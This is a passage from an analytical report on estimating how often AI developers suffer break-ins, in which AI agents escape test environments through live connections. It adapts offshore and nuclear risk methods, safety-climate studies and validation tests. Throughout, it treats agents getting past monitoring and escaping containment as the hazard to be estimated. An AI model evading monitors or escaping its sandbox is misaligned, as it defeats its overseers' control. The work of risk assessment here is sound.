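Now suppose the work doubles every year, from 250 set-ups to 500 and then 1,000, and there is one incident over the three years. The developer has done 1,750 set-ups, which is seven years' work at the original rate. The estimate is 1.5/(1.25 + 7) = 0.18 incidents per 250 set-ups. The following year will have 2,000 set-ups, so the expected number of incidents is 1.45. An analyst who counted three calendar years instead, and assumed the next would be like them, would expect 0.35, about a quarter as many.

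All this assumes that staff take as much care over each set-up as before. If the same staff have to do twice the work, time pressure will probably get worse, and the analyst should change that grade as well.

The frequency may change over time even if the workload does not. Halim (2019), in *Cumulative Risk Assessment to Analyze Increased Risk Due to Impaired Barriers*, studied the causes of 137 fires on US offshore installations and found that most became more frequent over time, while two, design flaws and inadequate analysis of a job's hazards beforehand, became less frequent. Halim modelled this with a power law, in which the expected number of events up to time t is proportional to t raised to some exponent. The current rate then equals the exponent times the average rate so far. With an exponent of 1.5, an average of 0.67 incidents a year would mean a current rate of 1.0.

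An AI developer with one or two incidents can't estimate such an exponent. It could estimate one for set-up errors, if it logs enough of them, or it could borrow a trend from something else and treat it as an assumption.

### When the system or the safeguards change

A developer that replaces its models every few months may have a record that describes a system it no longer runs. One remedy is to count old data at a discount, by multiplying each past year's incidents and exposure by a weight. If last year's record counts for half, the estimate is

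(0.5 + 0.5)/(1.25 + 0.5) = 0.57

instead of 0.67. Discounting moves the estimate back towards the prior's 0.40, because the record was worse than expected and now counts for less.

Discounting older data also makes the estimate depend on when an incident occurred. Suppose the weight given to each year's data halves with each year of age, and the developer has one incident in three years. The estimate is 0.50 if the incident was in the latest year and 0.25 if it was in the oldest. Without discounting, it is 0.35 in both cases.

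If the weights halve each year, a record of any length counts as at most two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). The ratio between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates therefore never falls below 1.23. At a company that changes this quickly, the organisational grades and any mistakes in them keep affecting the estimate, however long the record becomes.

Discounting gives old evidence less weight, whether the change raises the risk or lowers it. If the analyst knows which step has changed, it is better to adjust that step. A new model that gets past monitoring half the time, up from a quarter, would double the estimate to 1.33. A new safeguard that halves monitoring failures would instead cut it to 0.33, if it works as well as the developer hopes. If the staff are no longer rushed and the grades return to average, the analyst can divide the estimate by 1.6 to get 0.42, because the past record reflects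 conditions that have ended. A simple discount would give 0.57 in all three cases.

### Near misses as evidence

Counting only the developer's single incident ignores what happened in the rest of the 250 set-ups. Suppose the developer finds in its logs that four environments went into use with a live connection, and that monitoring stopped the agent in three of them. The fourth led to the incident. Halim uses near misses from a particular facility to update figures from the wider industry. An AI developer can do something similar by separately updating its estimates of how often an environment goes into use with a live connection and how often monitoring then fails to stop the agent.

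With the check adjusted, the analyst expected 250 × 0.01 × 0.64 = 1.6 open environments to go into use each year. A gamma prior with a = 0.5 and b = 0.31 has that mean. After four open environments go into use in one year, the estimate becomes (0.5 + 4)/(0.31 + 1), or 3.4 a year.

The chance that monitoring fails is a probability rather than a frequency, so it needs a different prior. Atwood tabulates suitable priors, and the one with a mean of 0.25 is equivalent to about 0.34 failures in 1.35 trials. After one failure in four real trials, the estimate is 1.34/5.35, which is still 0.25. Multiplying the two results gives 0.86 incidents a year, compared with 0.67 from the incident alone. Including the near misses also brings the adjusted estimate closer to the unadjusted one, reducing the ratio between them from 1.33 to 1.14, because four events provide more evidence about the organisation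 than one.

More near misses do not always raise the estimate. Suppose monitoring had stopped the agent all four times, so that the year had no incidents. Open environments would look more common than expected but monitoring would look more reliable, and the estimate would be 0.22, which happens to equal the estimate from the clean year alone. If there had been no open environments, the estimate would be 0.10. Both years have an incident count of zero, even though in the first the staff left connections open four times and relied on the last barrier.

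The evidence that monitoring has improved is also less reliable than the rest, because a stronger agent might get past the monitor that stopped four weaker ones. The estimate would then be far too low. The analyst should keep the near misses as evidence about staff errors and test monitoring again with each new model.

Another weakness of near-miss counts is that they go up when staff start logging more carefully. An automatic test that runs in every environment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report.

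### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the main case of one incident in one year, with the check adjusted and an estimate of 0.67 for the next year. Each row changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Input | Range tried | Incidents expected next year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents counted in the first year | 0 to 3 | 0.22 to 1.56 | 7.0 |
| Starting frequency | 0.06 to 1.1 a year | 0.24 to 1.17 | 4.8 |
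| Set-ups next year | 125 to 500 | 0.33 to 1.33 | 4.0 |
| Steps adjusted | None to all three | 0.50 to 1.01 | 2.0 |
| Weight on the first year's record | None to full | 0.40 to 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Share of incidents detected | 100% to 25% | 0.67 to 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Multiplier for the check | 1.15 to 2.36 | 0.55 to 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Open environments in use, including the incident | 1 to 10 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 1.5 |
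| Strength of the prior (a, with the mean fixed) | 2 to 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 1.3 |

The order depends on the ranges, and the ranges are not equally likely. The range for the starting frequency is the experts' 90% interval, and the multipliers come from BORA's narrowest and widest published ranges. The other ranges are illustrative.

The number of incidents affects the estimate most, and it depends partly on how an incident is defined. If one misunderstanding with a contractor leads to three breaches, an analyst who counts each breach gets 1.56, while one who counts the misunderstanding once gets 0.67. The insurer can remove this difference by writing the counting rule into the policy, and it can also ask the developer how many environments it plans to set up next year. Both steps take little effort and improve the estimate more than arguing over whether communication deserves a C or a D.

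The starting frequency is harder to improve. Before any incidents, the estimate is proportional to it, so its range of 0.06 to 1.1 produces an 18-fold spread. One year's record reduces the spread to 4.8-fold, and three years with one incident reduce it to 2.5-fold. A longer record does not reduce the effect of errors in next year's exposure, because the analyst multiplies by that exposure after the update.

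More than one input can also be wrong at the same time. If the developer detects only half its incidents and doubles its set-ups, the estimate is 1.71, which is higher than the estimate in any single row of the table.

Some organisational factors may still be important even though the multiplier has a modest effect. Vatn measures a factor's importance by shifting its expected state slightly, keeping the uncertainty about it the same, and dividing the change in frequency by the size of the shift. For a factor that affects the frequency only through other factors, such as management of tasks, the analyst shifts all the factors under it together.

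A simpler version changes one grade at a time. With the offshore weights used to get the 1.6, improving time pressure from F to E would lower the frequency before any incidents from 0.40 to 0.37, and improving communication from D to C would lower it to 0.34. If work practice slipped from C to D, the frequency would rise to 0.55. Work practice has nearly half the weight, so its grade most deserves a second look, but an assessor looking for the worst grades would pass over it because it is only average.

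## How accurate organisational adjustments have proved

An analyst who multiplies a frequency by 1.6 because staff are rushed assumes that badly run organisations have more incidents, that assessors can recognise them, and that the formula converts the assessors' grades into the right multiplier. Researchers in offshore oil and the chemical industry have found moderate evidence that staff surveys predict incidents. Much less is known about whether assessors grade consistently, and almost nothing about whether a complete model such as BORA gets the frequency right. None of the studies below involved AI developers.

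### Whether staff surveys predict incidents

Most of the evidence concerns safety climate, which is how employees perceive their workplace's safety policies, procedures and everyday practices. Researchers average employees' survey answers at each site and compare the averages with the site's incidents.

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compares survey responses from 2,188 people at one oil and gas company with leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey. The scores also explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did, which is encouraging for adding organisational factors to a technical model. But leaks are counted per installation, so the sample size is 28, not 2,188. With a sample that small, even a fairly strong hypothetical correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval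 from about 0.16 to 0.74.

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. They matched the answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites with each site's incidents in the year before and the year after a survey in 2007. Employees rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. A negative correlation means that sites with better ratings had fewer incidents:

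| Statement | Type of incident | Year before survey | Year after survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine housekeeping is good | Minor fires and explosions | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Routine housekeeping is good | Moderate fires and explosions | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Routine housekeeping is good | Moderate environmental releases | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| Safety problems are promptly corrected | Minor fires and explosions | −0.35 | −0.34 |
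| Systems prevent large backlogs | Moderate environmental releases | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Staff always stop to assess hazards before a job | Minor fires and explosions | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Managers focus on process safety in audits | Minor fires and explosions | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Housekeeping predicted incidents better than the statements about audits and hazard assessment, which sound more relevant. Payne and colleagues suggest that some statements did not predict incidents because nearly every site did well on them. That could be true of stopping to assess hazards, where the sites differed little. It is a poor explanation for why the statement that operators may shut equipment down when a safety device fails was unrelated to incidents, because sites differed more on that statement than on housekeeping.

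Some of these correlations are probably due to chance. With 12 statements, three types of incident and four levels of severity, there are 144 correlations with the following year's incidents. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would make about seven of them significant, and only five were. All five point in the expected direction and concern either housekeeping or the prompt correction of problems, so those two statements may well have a real relationship with incidents. The study gives little reason to think the other ten predict anything.

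Even the strongest correlation, −0.44, means the ratings account for only 19% of the variation in minor fires between sites. A correlation also does not give an adjustment multiplier. If every untidy site had exactly 5% more fires than every tidy one, the correlation would be perfect but the multiplier would be only 1.05. Payne and colleagues appear, too, to have used the number of incidents at each site without dividing by the site's size.

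The most serious incidents, such as those causing over $150,000 in property damage, were too rare to analyse. A survey that predicts smaller incidents may not predict these, which matters to an insurer. Companies with excellent records on staff injuries have still had disasters, including the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

*Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined earlier surveys from three Norwegian offshore installations that had come close to a major accident, to see whether managers could have noticed a problem. Only one installation scored below the industry average a year before its near-accident, and the trends were so small that managers might not have acted on them. If about half of all installations score below average, three chosen at random would typically include one or two that do, so the surveys did no better than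 chance. Three cases can't show that such surveys are useless, but these mostly failed to identify risk at individual installations, and an insurer assessing a single AI developer faces the same kind of task.

Larger samples have not settled whether survey answers predict incidents. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues analysed the answers of 49,500 people from eight rounds of a survey between 2001 and 2015. They grouped the questions into factors, tested whether these predicted leaks and spills, and found only "some support" for the idea that safety climate and psychosocial conditions do.

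### Why accident investigations look more convincing

Investigators of individual accidents nearly always find organisational faults. Ghosh and Apostolakis, in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, describe an analysis of 48 events at US nuclear plants, 37 of which had human errors among their root causes. The analysts found 270 errors in those 37 events. They attributed 23 to inadequate knowledge or training and 15 to communication. Another 33 were failures to learn from earlier warnings or correct known problems, which fits the survey result about prompt correction.

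In 2003, fuel overheated in a cleaning tank at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary. Staff had only a few months to design, build and test the cleaning system, and investigators concluded that the sense of urgency had made the safety assessment and design review less rigorous. This is much more direct evidence about time pressure than a survey answer. Something similar might happen at an AI developer that needs a test environment before a release.

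Investigators rarely examine organisations where nothing went wrong. Suppose they find poor communication behind 80% of incidents. If communication is also poor in 70% of ordinary weeks, an incident is only 1.7 times as likely when communication is poor. If communication is poor in just 20% of ordinary weeks, an incident is 16 times as likely. The investigations would look the same in both cases, so the analyst can't get a multiplier from them without knowing how often communication is poor in ordinary weeks.

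### Surveys also reflect past incidents

A poor survey score may be a result of incidents rather than a cause. People who have just been through a leak are likely to rate their managers lower on safety. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks*, the survey scores were also significantly related to leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Payne and colleagues found that safety climate correlated about as strongly with past incidents as with later ones, and they cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation with past incidents was slightly stronger.

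Surveying staff about climate before the incidents happen only partly solves this, because earlier incidents can affect the scores. Suppose the scores correlate at −0.5 with last year's leaks, because leaks make staff gloomy, and leaks in one year correlate at 0.6 with leaks in the next, because the same old equipment keeps leaking. The scores will then have a correlation of about −0.3 with next year's leaks, even if safety climate has no effect on leaks. To rule this out, researchers need to show that the scores still predict leaks among installations with the same past record.

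If survey answers only reflected past incidents, they should usually correlate less strongly with incidents after the survey than with those before it. The correlation between housekeeping and minor fires was about equally strong before the survey (−0.40) and after it (−0.44), so staff were probably not just reacting to the previous year's fires. A lasting difference between sites, such as the age of the equipment, could still produce both figures. Each figure is also uncertain by about ±0.2.

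Cross-sectional studies, which collect all their data at one time, show even less about the direction of cause, because they can't separate the effect of safety climate on injuries from the effect of an injury on a worker's opinion of their employer. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (Shabani, Moen and colleagues, 2025) is one such study, based on interviews with 321 production workers and 50 managers at four sites in Tanzania. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) is another, based on a survey of Korean workers.

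A score can help forecast incidents even if past incidents caused it, just as a fever can help a doctor diagnose an infection. But an analyst who also updates the estimate with those incidents counts the same evidence twice. Improving the score is also no reason by itself to expect fewer incidents.

Differences in reporting cause a separate problem. Staff at a well-run site may be more willing to report near misses, which makes the site look worse. Suppose one site has 40 near misses and reports half of them, while a better-run site has 25 and reports 80%. Both record 20, so the records show no difference between them. The chemical company's data may show a trace of this effect. Housekeeping had a correlation of only −0.10 with environmental near misses, compared with −0.42 with moderate releases in the year after the survey, and moderate releases are harder to overlook. However, near-miss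 counts varied enormously between sites, and a few sites with very high counts could also have hidden a relationship.

Reporting bias of this kind makes a good organisation look no better than a bad one, so the true effect of organisational factors could be larger than the studies suggest. The underestimate could be greater at AI developers, because many incidents have come to light only when a company searched its own records.

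### Whether assessors agree

BORA depends on people giving sensible grades, and in its own case study the grades did not match the platform's leak record. Haugen and colleagues asked two or three operations staff to grade an offshore platform from A to F for each factor. Nobody gave a grade below D. After weighting, no multiplier was above 1, so the staff had in effect rated the platform as average or better for every event, although it had had more leaks than average.

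The researchers weren't sure whether the staff were too optimistic or the platform really was well run. They also suspected that clearer definitions would have led people to use the whole scale. The definitions did discourage low grades. The staff's guide defined an F as the worst practice in the industry, with unacceptable conditions that fell significantly short of the minimum legal requirements. To give an F, staff would have had to say that their own workplace was breaking the rules. The guide described D and E only as intermediate levels.

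Haugen and colleagues had the impression that the staff mostly agreed with each other. But they kept no complete record of the individual grades, so nobody can check this. Agreement is also easy to overestimate when everyone uses the same few grades. Suppose two assessors each give a C to 70% of the factors, a B to 15% and a D to 15% (invented figures). If they graded at random in those proportions, they would still agree 53.5% of the time. If they actually agree on 60%, the usual correction for chance, called Cohen's kappa, is

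(0.60 − 0.535)/(1 − 0.535) = 0.14

where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The assessors would seem to agree on most factors, but their grades would contain very little shared information about the organisation.

Pence tried to depend less on assessors by having a computer analyse the reports that US nuclear plants file about events. *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence, 2020) estimates the probability of poor training quality at 7.03 × 10⁻⁷, less than one in a million. Yet in just 37 events, analysts attributed 23 errors to inadequate knowledge or training. The two figures measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an assessor who took the probability to mean that training is almost never poor would grade it very differently from one who read the investigations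 of those events.

Nuclear researchers have tested the prediction of individual errors more directly. In an international study and a later US one, they compared the predictions of human reliability methods with what crews did in control-room simulators. Barry Kirwan led a separate validation of THERP, HEART and a third method called JHEDI, using tasks with known error rates. These tests are most relevant to the starting probabilities and to factors within a single task, such as how many minutes a crew has. They can't test a grade for how well a whole company communicates. Simulators are also poorly suited to studying rare errors. If an error has a probability of 0.001, there is only about a 2% chance of seeing it at all among 20 crews.

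### Whether the complete models get the frequency right

The BORA case study comes closest to testing a complete model, but one platform can't prove the model wrong. If an average platform has two leaks over some period, a platform whose true multiplier is 0.8 would still have a 22% chance of three or more. Haugen and colleagues also refer only to the number of leaks, which may be high because a platform is large or busy.

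The multipliers also depend on whether a D counts as 2.5, as the case-study team assumed, or as 4, as in BORA's formula. If a factor graded D has 20% of the weight for an event and the other factors are all graded B, the multiplier is 0.94 with the team's value and 1.24 with the formula's. If the team had used 4, some of the multipliers below 1 might therefore have been above 1, and the staff's grades would have seemed more consistent with the platform's leaks.

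The team also calculated separate multipliers from each of its other three sources. The staff survey gave only small adjustments, which could mean that the platform was close to average or that the survey was too insensitive to show a difference. For the accident investigations, the team compared how often each cause occurred with how often the model predicted it, then chose the adjustments by judgement. The four sources all gave different results, and with a single platform there was no good way to find out which was right.

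Haugen and colleagues ask how anyone can trust numbers that depend on so many assumptions, and answer that the numbers matter less than what the team learns from a systematic analysis. This is a reasonable defence for a platform manager deciding which check to improve, but it is much less help to an insurer, who needs the number itself to set a premium.

Risk_OMT, BORA's successor, has not clearly done better. Gran and colleagues published an evaluation of it in 2012. In *Measures against hydrocarbon leaks* (2017), Dahl, Kilskar and colleagues searched the literature for ways to evaluate measures meant to prevent leaks. They found that BORA and Risk_OMT model the effect of a proposed measure, but found no method for evaluating the observed effect. It therefore seems unlikely that the 2012 evaluation compared Risk_OMT's predictions with later leaks. A model can pass a plausibility test, such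 as giving a higher frequency when the grades are worse, and still be wrong by a factor of five.

Dahl and colleagues were not surprised by this gap, because leaks are too rare for before-and-after statistics. A simple comparison would also be misleading, because the number of leaks in the Norwegian industry fell significantly over 15 years, mostly in the first ten. A platform that introduced a new check during those ten years would probably have had fewer leaks afterwards even if the check did nothing.

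In 2019, validation of this family of methods was still "an unexplored domain", according to Lee, Landucci and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems*. They add that BORA and Risk_OMT are difficult to use in practice because it is hard to supply them with relevant data. To show how validation might work, they chose a newer method called the risk barometer, which updates an installation's risk using indicators of how well its safety barriers are working. They suggest three kinds of check:

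| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reality check | Compare the analysis with past accidents at similar installations | The method may list the right causes but give them the wrong frequencies |
| Benchmark | Compare the results with those of another method | Both methods may be wrong in the same way |
| Peer review | Ask technical experts to examine the results | The experts may share the analyst's assumptions |

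Lee and colleagues benchmarked the risk barometer against a more established method, TEC2O. Both calculate a weighted sum of indicator scores, so some agreement between them is built in. An AI developer could do all three checks in a few weeks. They are worth doing because they can reveal missing causes and odd results in the arithmetic, but none of them would show whether an estimate of 0.40 incidents a year is more accurate than one of 0.25.

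Ghosh and Apostolakis reported in 2005 that the nuclear power industry's risk assessments mostly did not model organisational factors explicitly, although the uncertainty ranges for equipment failures might partly reflect their effects. Fifteen years later, Pence wrote that how to include these factors was still debated.

### How many incidents a real test would need

A direct test would divide AI developers into two groups with equal exposure, one with good grades and one with bad grades, and count the incidents in each. Suppose the badly graded group really does have twice the frequency. Two-thirds of the incidents should then come from that group, compared with half if the grades mean nothing. Testing the grades is therefore like testing whether a coin is fair, and the number of incidents needed in both groups together is about

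n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

where p is the share expected from the badly graded group. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 2/3, the top of the fraction is 1.89 and the bottom is 0.0278, so n is about 70.

The earlier table of break-ins lists five in 2026. At five a year, the test would take this long:

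| True difference in frequency | Share from the badly graded group | Incidents needed | Years at five a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 62% | 145 | 29 |
| 2 times | 67% | 70 | 14 |
| 3 times | 75% | 29 | 6 |
| 5 times | 83% | 15 | 3 |

A multiplier of 1.6, as in the worked example, would take about 29 years to confirm. Only a very large difference could be detected soon. If Anthropic's first three break-ins count as one incident because they shared a cause, there were only three incidents in 2026, and testing for a twofold difference would take 23 years.

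The test would be faster if incidents became more common. If they doubled every year, there would be 75 within four years, but most of them would involve models that didn't exist when the assessor gave the grades.

Even 70 incidents would not be enough if the groups differed in other ways. Developers with bad grades might also have more capable models or run more cyber evaluations, and the comparison would then measure those differences too. There are about six large developers, too few for the analyst to balance the groups by choosing similar companies. One developer with several unrelated incidents in a year could also decide the result.

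A single developer's record is even less informative. In the worked example, one incident in a year is 1.4 times as likely under the adjusted frequency of 0.40 as under the unadjusted 0.25, and a year without incidents is 0.86 times as likely. Someone who initially thought the two frequencies equally likely to be right would change their view only slightly after either result.

### Tests that could start sooner

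Agreement between assessors can be measured without any incidents. A developer could give two teams the same documents and interviews, have the teams grade every factor separately, and keep their first answers. The teams should compare the resulting frequencies as well as the letter grades, because a one-grade disagreement about a heavily weighted factor changes the frequency far more than one about a minor factor.

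The same exercise could measure optimism if the developer's staff formed one team and outsiders formed the other. If the staff's grades were consistently one step higher, an insurer would know how to correct a self-assessment from that company. The exercise could also reveal hindsight bias if half of the outside assessors learned that the company had had a break-in, while the rest saw only the evidence from before it. Any systematic difference between their grades would come from knowing the outcome.

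A developer can test a weight quickly using checks of test environments, because it can plant as many faults as it likes. Suppose the analyst's grades imply that rushed reviewers miss 40% of faults and unhurried reviewers miss 20%. The developer would need to plant about 82 faults for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which is a lot of work but possible within a year. Assigning reviewers at random to tight or generous deadlines would also avoid the reverse causation that makes surveys so hard to interpret. The experiment should use environments that will never go into service.

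Insurers could also test whether the grades put developers in the right order. They would fix the grades in January and, at the end of the year, rank the developers by their rate of some common minor event. With only six developers, Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure of how well two rankings agree, has to reach about 0.83 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The grades would still pass if the first and second developers swapped places, the third and fourth did the same, and so did the fifth and sixth. Two or three years of consistent results would be much more persuasive than one, provided the grades changed enough between years for the later results to be new evidence.

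Forecasts of minor events would test the size of the multiplier as well as the order. Suppose an automatic test finds a certain faulty setting in 20% of environments, or 50 a year on average. An analyst who thinks rushed staff make 1.6 times as many errors would forecast 80 in a rushed year. If the test finds 70, that result is about 18 times as likely under the forecast of 80 as under the forecast of 50, assuming the faults occur independently. Live internet connections are too rare for this at one developer, since 70 of them would take 28 years at 2.5 a year. One year of minor faults could therefore provide far more evidence about the multiplier than a decade of break-ins.

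The analyst has to publish both forecasts in advance, and every environment needs the same automatic test to avoid reporting bias. The choice of minor event also matters. Staff injuries are a poor guide to oil-rig blowouts, partly because someone can fall on the stairs when nothing is wrong with the well. For an AI developer, a faulty network setting that a colleague catches in time is a better choice, because the same error leads to a break-in when nobody catches it.

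## What such an estimate can support, and how to report it

An estimate of 0.40 incidents a year may be badly wrong and still be good enough for some decisions. When a developer compares two of its own barriers, a mistake in the number of set-ups cancels out because it affects both options equally, but the same mistake remains in full when a regulator compares the estimate with a fixed limit. The uses below are ordered from those that need the least accuracy to those that need the most.

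### How large an error would reverse the decision

An estimate needs the least accuracy when it is used to find the weakest barrier. The invented developer's check misses 40% of live connections, and its monitoring fails 25% of the time. Suppose it can reduce only one of these failure rates to 10%. Improving the check would cut the frequency from 0.25 to 0.06 incidents a year, while improving the monitoring would cut it to 0.10, so the check is the better choice. If the starting frequency were ten times too low, the results would be 0.63 and 1.0, and the check would still be better. A multiplier that affects both barriers equally doesn't change the choice either. The choice reverses only if monitoring actually fails more often than the check, for instance because its multiplier is more than 1.6 times the check's. A trial with 20 planted faults can't rule this out, because the check's true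 miss rate could be as low as 19%, below monitoring's 25%, so the developer should plant more faults before spending much.

Murray and colleagues say that finding such bottlenecks is one of the main uses of their risk models. They also use the models to decide what to measure next, by finding the input whose uncertainty most affects the result. Neither use requires an accurate total.

Comparing two safeguards at one firm is almost as easy if both act on the same chain of events. If they act on different chains, the analyst also needs to know how often each chain leads to an incident relative to the other. Suppose one safeguard would halve the 0.25 incidents a year from faulty set-ups, and another would prevent 80% of the 0.1 a year in which agents get round working controls. The first would prevent 0.125 incidents a year and the second 0.08. The second would prevent more if the true figure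 for agents getting round controls were above 0.16, or if a multiplier below 0.64 applied to faulty set-ups. To decide whether either safeguard is worth its cost, the developer needs the actual frequencies.

An error in the starting frequency doesn't affect a ranking of firms if the assessor uses the same frequency for all of them, but an error in one firm's grades can change the order. Suppose two developers with equal exposure have multipliers of 1.6 and 1.2. With the offshore weights and a range up to 5 times the average, moving the second developer's work practice grade from C to D adds 0.6 to its multiplier, which raises it to 1.8 and reverses the ranking. An assessor might therefore be able to separate clearly good developers from clearly bad ones, but should not publish a ranking from first to sixth.

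An insurance price depends on the frequency itself. Suppose an insurer charges $10 million a year and expects an average loss of $20 million per incident (invented figures). At 0.40 incidents a year, it expects to pay $8 million a year in claims. Above 0.5, it loses money on average, which happens if the true starting frequency or multiplier is more than 25% higher than the insurer assumed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for car insurers. For the invented developer, the experts' range of 0.06 to 1.1 incidents a year implies annual claims of $1.2 million to $22 million, even before any adjustment. An insurer can still offer cover if it caps the payout, charges extra for the uncertainty and revises the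 price every year.

The estimated average loss may also be too low. Touzet and colleagues report that analysts who apply FAIR, a framework for expressing cyber risk in money, often simplify the calculation, for example by assuming that risk factors are independent or that extreme losses are very rare. These assumptions can understate the largest losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

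### Testing compliance with an absolute limit

Established industries use absolute limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight-hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if the risk of death to a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year.

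Suppose a regulator allowed each AI developer 0.3 break-ins a year. The invented developer would pass on the unadjusted estimate of 0.25 but fail on the adjusted estimate of 0.40. Any multiplier above 1.2 would make it fail. But if the multiplier of 1.6 is right and the true starting frequency is below 0.19, a quarter less than the estimate, the developer should pass. Neither the multiplier nor the starting frequency is known well enough to settle such a close case.

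A limit far outside the plausible range is easier to apply. If the regulator allowed one break-in per 1,000 years, the developer would fail at every frequency in the experts' range. But proving that a developer meets such a limit would be extremely hard, because by the rule of three it would take 3,000 developer-years without an incident.

The regulator also has to specify the unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can look improbable per interaction with an AI system and probable over a year. The invented developer's 0.40 incidents a year is only 0.0016 per set-up. The same paper describes a choice between using the upper end of an uncertain estimate, which is more cautious, and the lower end, which avoids unnecessary requirements. With a range of 0.06 to 1.1 and a limit of 0.3, the developer passes at the lower end and fails at the upper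 end, so the regulator should choose which end to use before anyone calculates an estimate.

The developer may also have set no limit to compare the estimate with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero on the criterion of defining risk tolerance through numerical severity and probability, because its framework contained no such definition.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to inform decisions about AI, but not to determine them while risk estimates are so unreliable. They would mainly use the limits to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Limits on incident frequency should also inform decisions without determining them, because an estimate near the limit is a good reason to investigate a developer but not to shut it down.

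Another option is to require something an inspector can check directly. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. As Touzet and colleagues explain, it requires measurements and tests rather than probabilistic assessments, which nobody can verify. A regulator could similarly require every test environment to pass an escape test before use. The result would be much easier to verify than an estimated frequency, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because a stronger agent might find a way out that the test missed.

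### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify this to them, so it needs a good reason to believe the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ways a forecaster could provide such a reason, and find that each fails for extinction.

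An inductive estimate generalises from past cases, as a car insurer's does, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A deductive estimate follows from a reliable model of the world. Scientists can estimate how often huge asteroids hit the Earth by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and governance. A subjective estimate relies on the forecaster's judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the expert forecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

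Forecasters' track records don't help much, because scoring rules barely penalise people for overestimating very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts.

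Their argument is about existential risk in public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they support forecasting AI milestones such as benchmark results. Their argument therefore doesn't extend to an insurer pricing cover for break-ins, though some of their premises still apply.

The inductive premise is weaker for break-ins, because they recur and each developer gradually builds up its own record. It applies almost in full to an incident that no developer has yet caused. The rates borrowed from rockets and nuclear reactors differed by a factor of 67, and nobody could show which was the better comparison.

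The deductive premise applies to only some steps. A developer can model the chain from a faulty set-up to a break-in and measure how often its staff leave a connection open. How an agent behaves once it is online is much harder to model. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance, and Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended environments.

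Analysts' track records are far more useful for common errors than for extinction, because a developer can soon check its logs to see whose forecast was closer. The original objection still applies to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

AI developers probably have the opposite bias, toward underestimating risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage artificially low estimates, and a developer whose licence or premium depends on the result has a reason to rate itself too favourably. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately don't address underestimation, because they are responding to people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

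How much justification the estimate needs depends on who acts on it. An insurer and a developer can agree to use a rough figure in a contract. But a regulator that closes a company because its estimated incident frequency is 0.40 rather than 0.25 should be able to show the company better evidence for the organisational-factor multiplier than anyone now has.

Advocates of quantitative risk modelling reply that uncertain numbers are still useful. According to Touzet and colleagues, numbers help analysts compare scenarios, find the step where a safeguard would help most, decide which uncertainties to study and state how confident they are. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than vague ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers know they need to review it, but a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

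This reply is convincing for comparisons within one developer and for steps that happen often enough to check. It is much less so for the overall frequency, because a year of incidents is barely enough to distinguish 0.40 from 0.25. Both papers come from SaferAI, which develops such models, but both concede problems with using them. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on expert opinion, can't produce a figure for total risk and have little real-world data to test their results against.

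Official approval of a method would not settle whether its estimates can be trusted. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what this is. Analysts estimating incident frequencies can already do what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters, which is to explain their process and evidence so that others can judge the number for themselves.

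### Giving bounds instead of one probability

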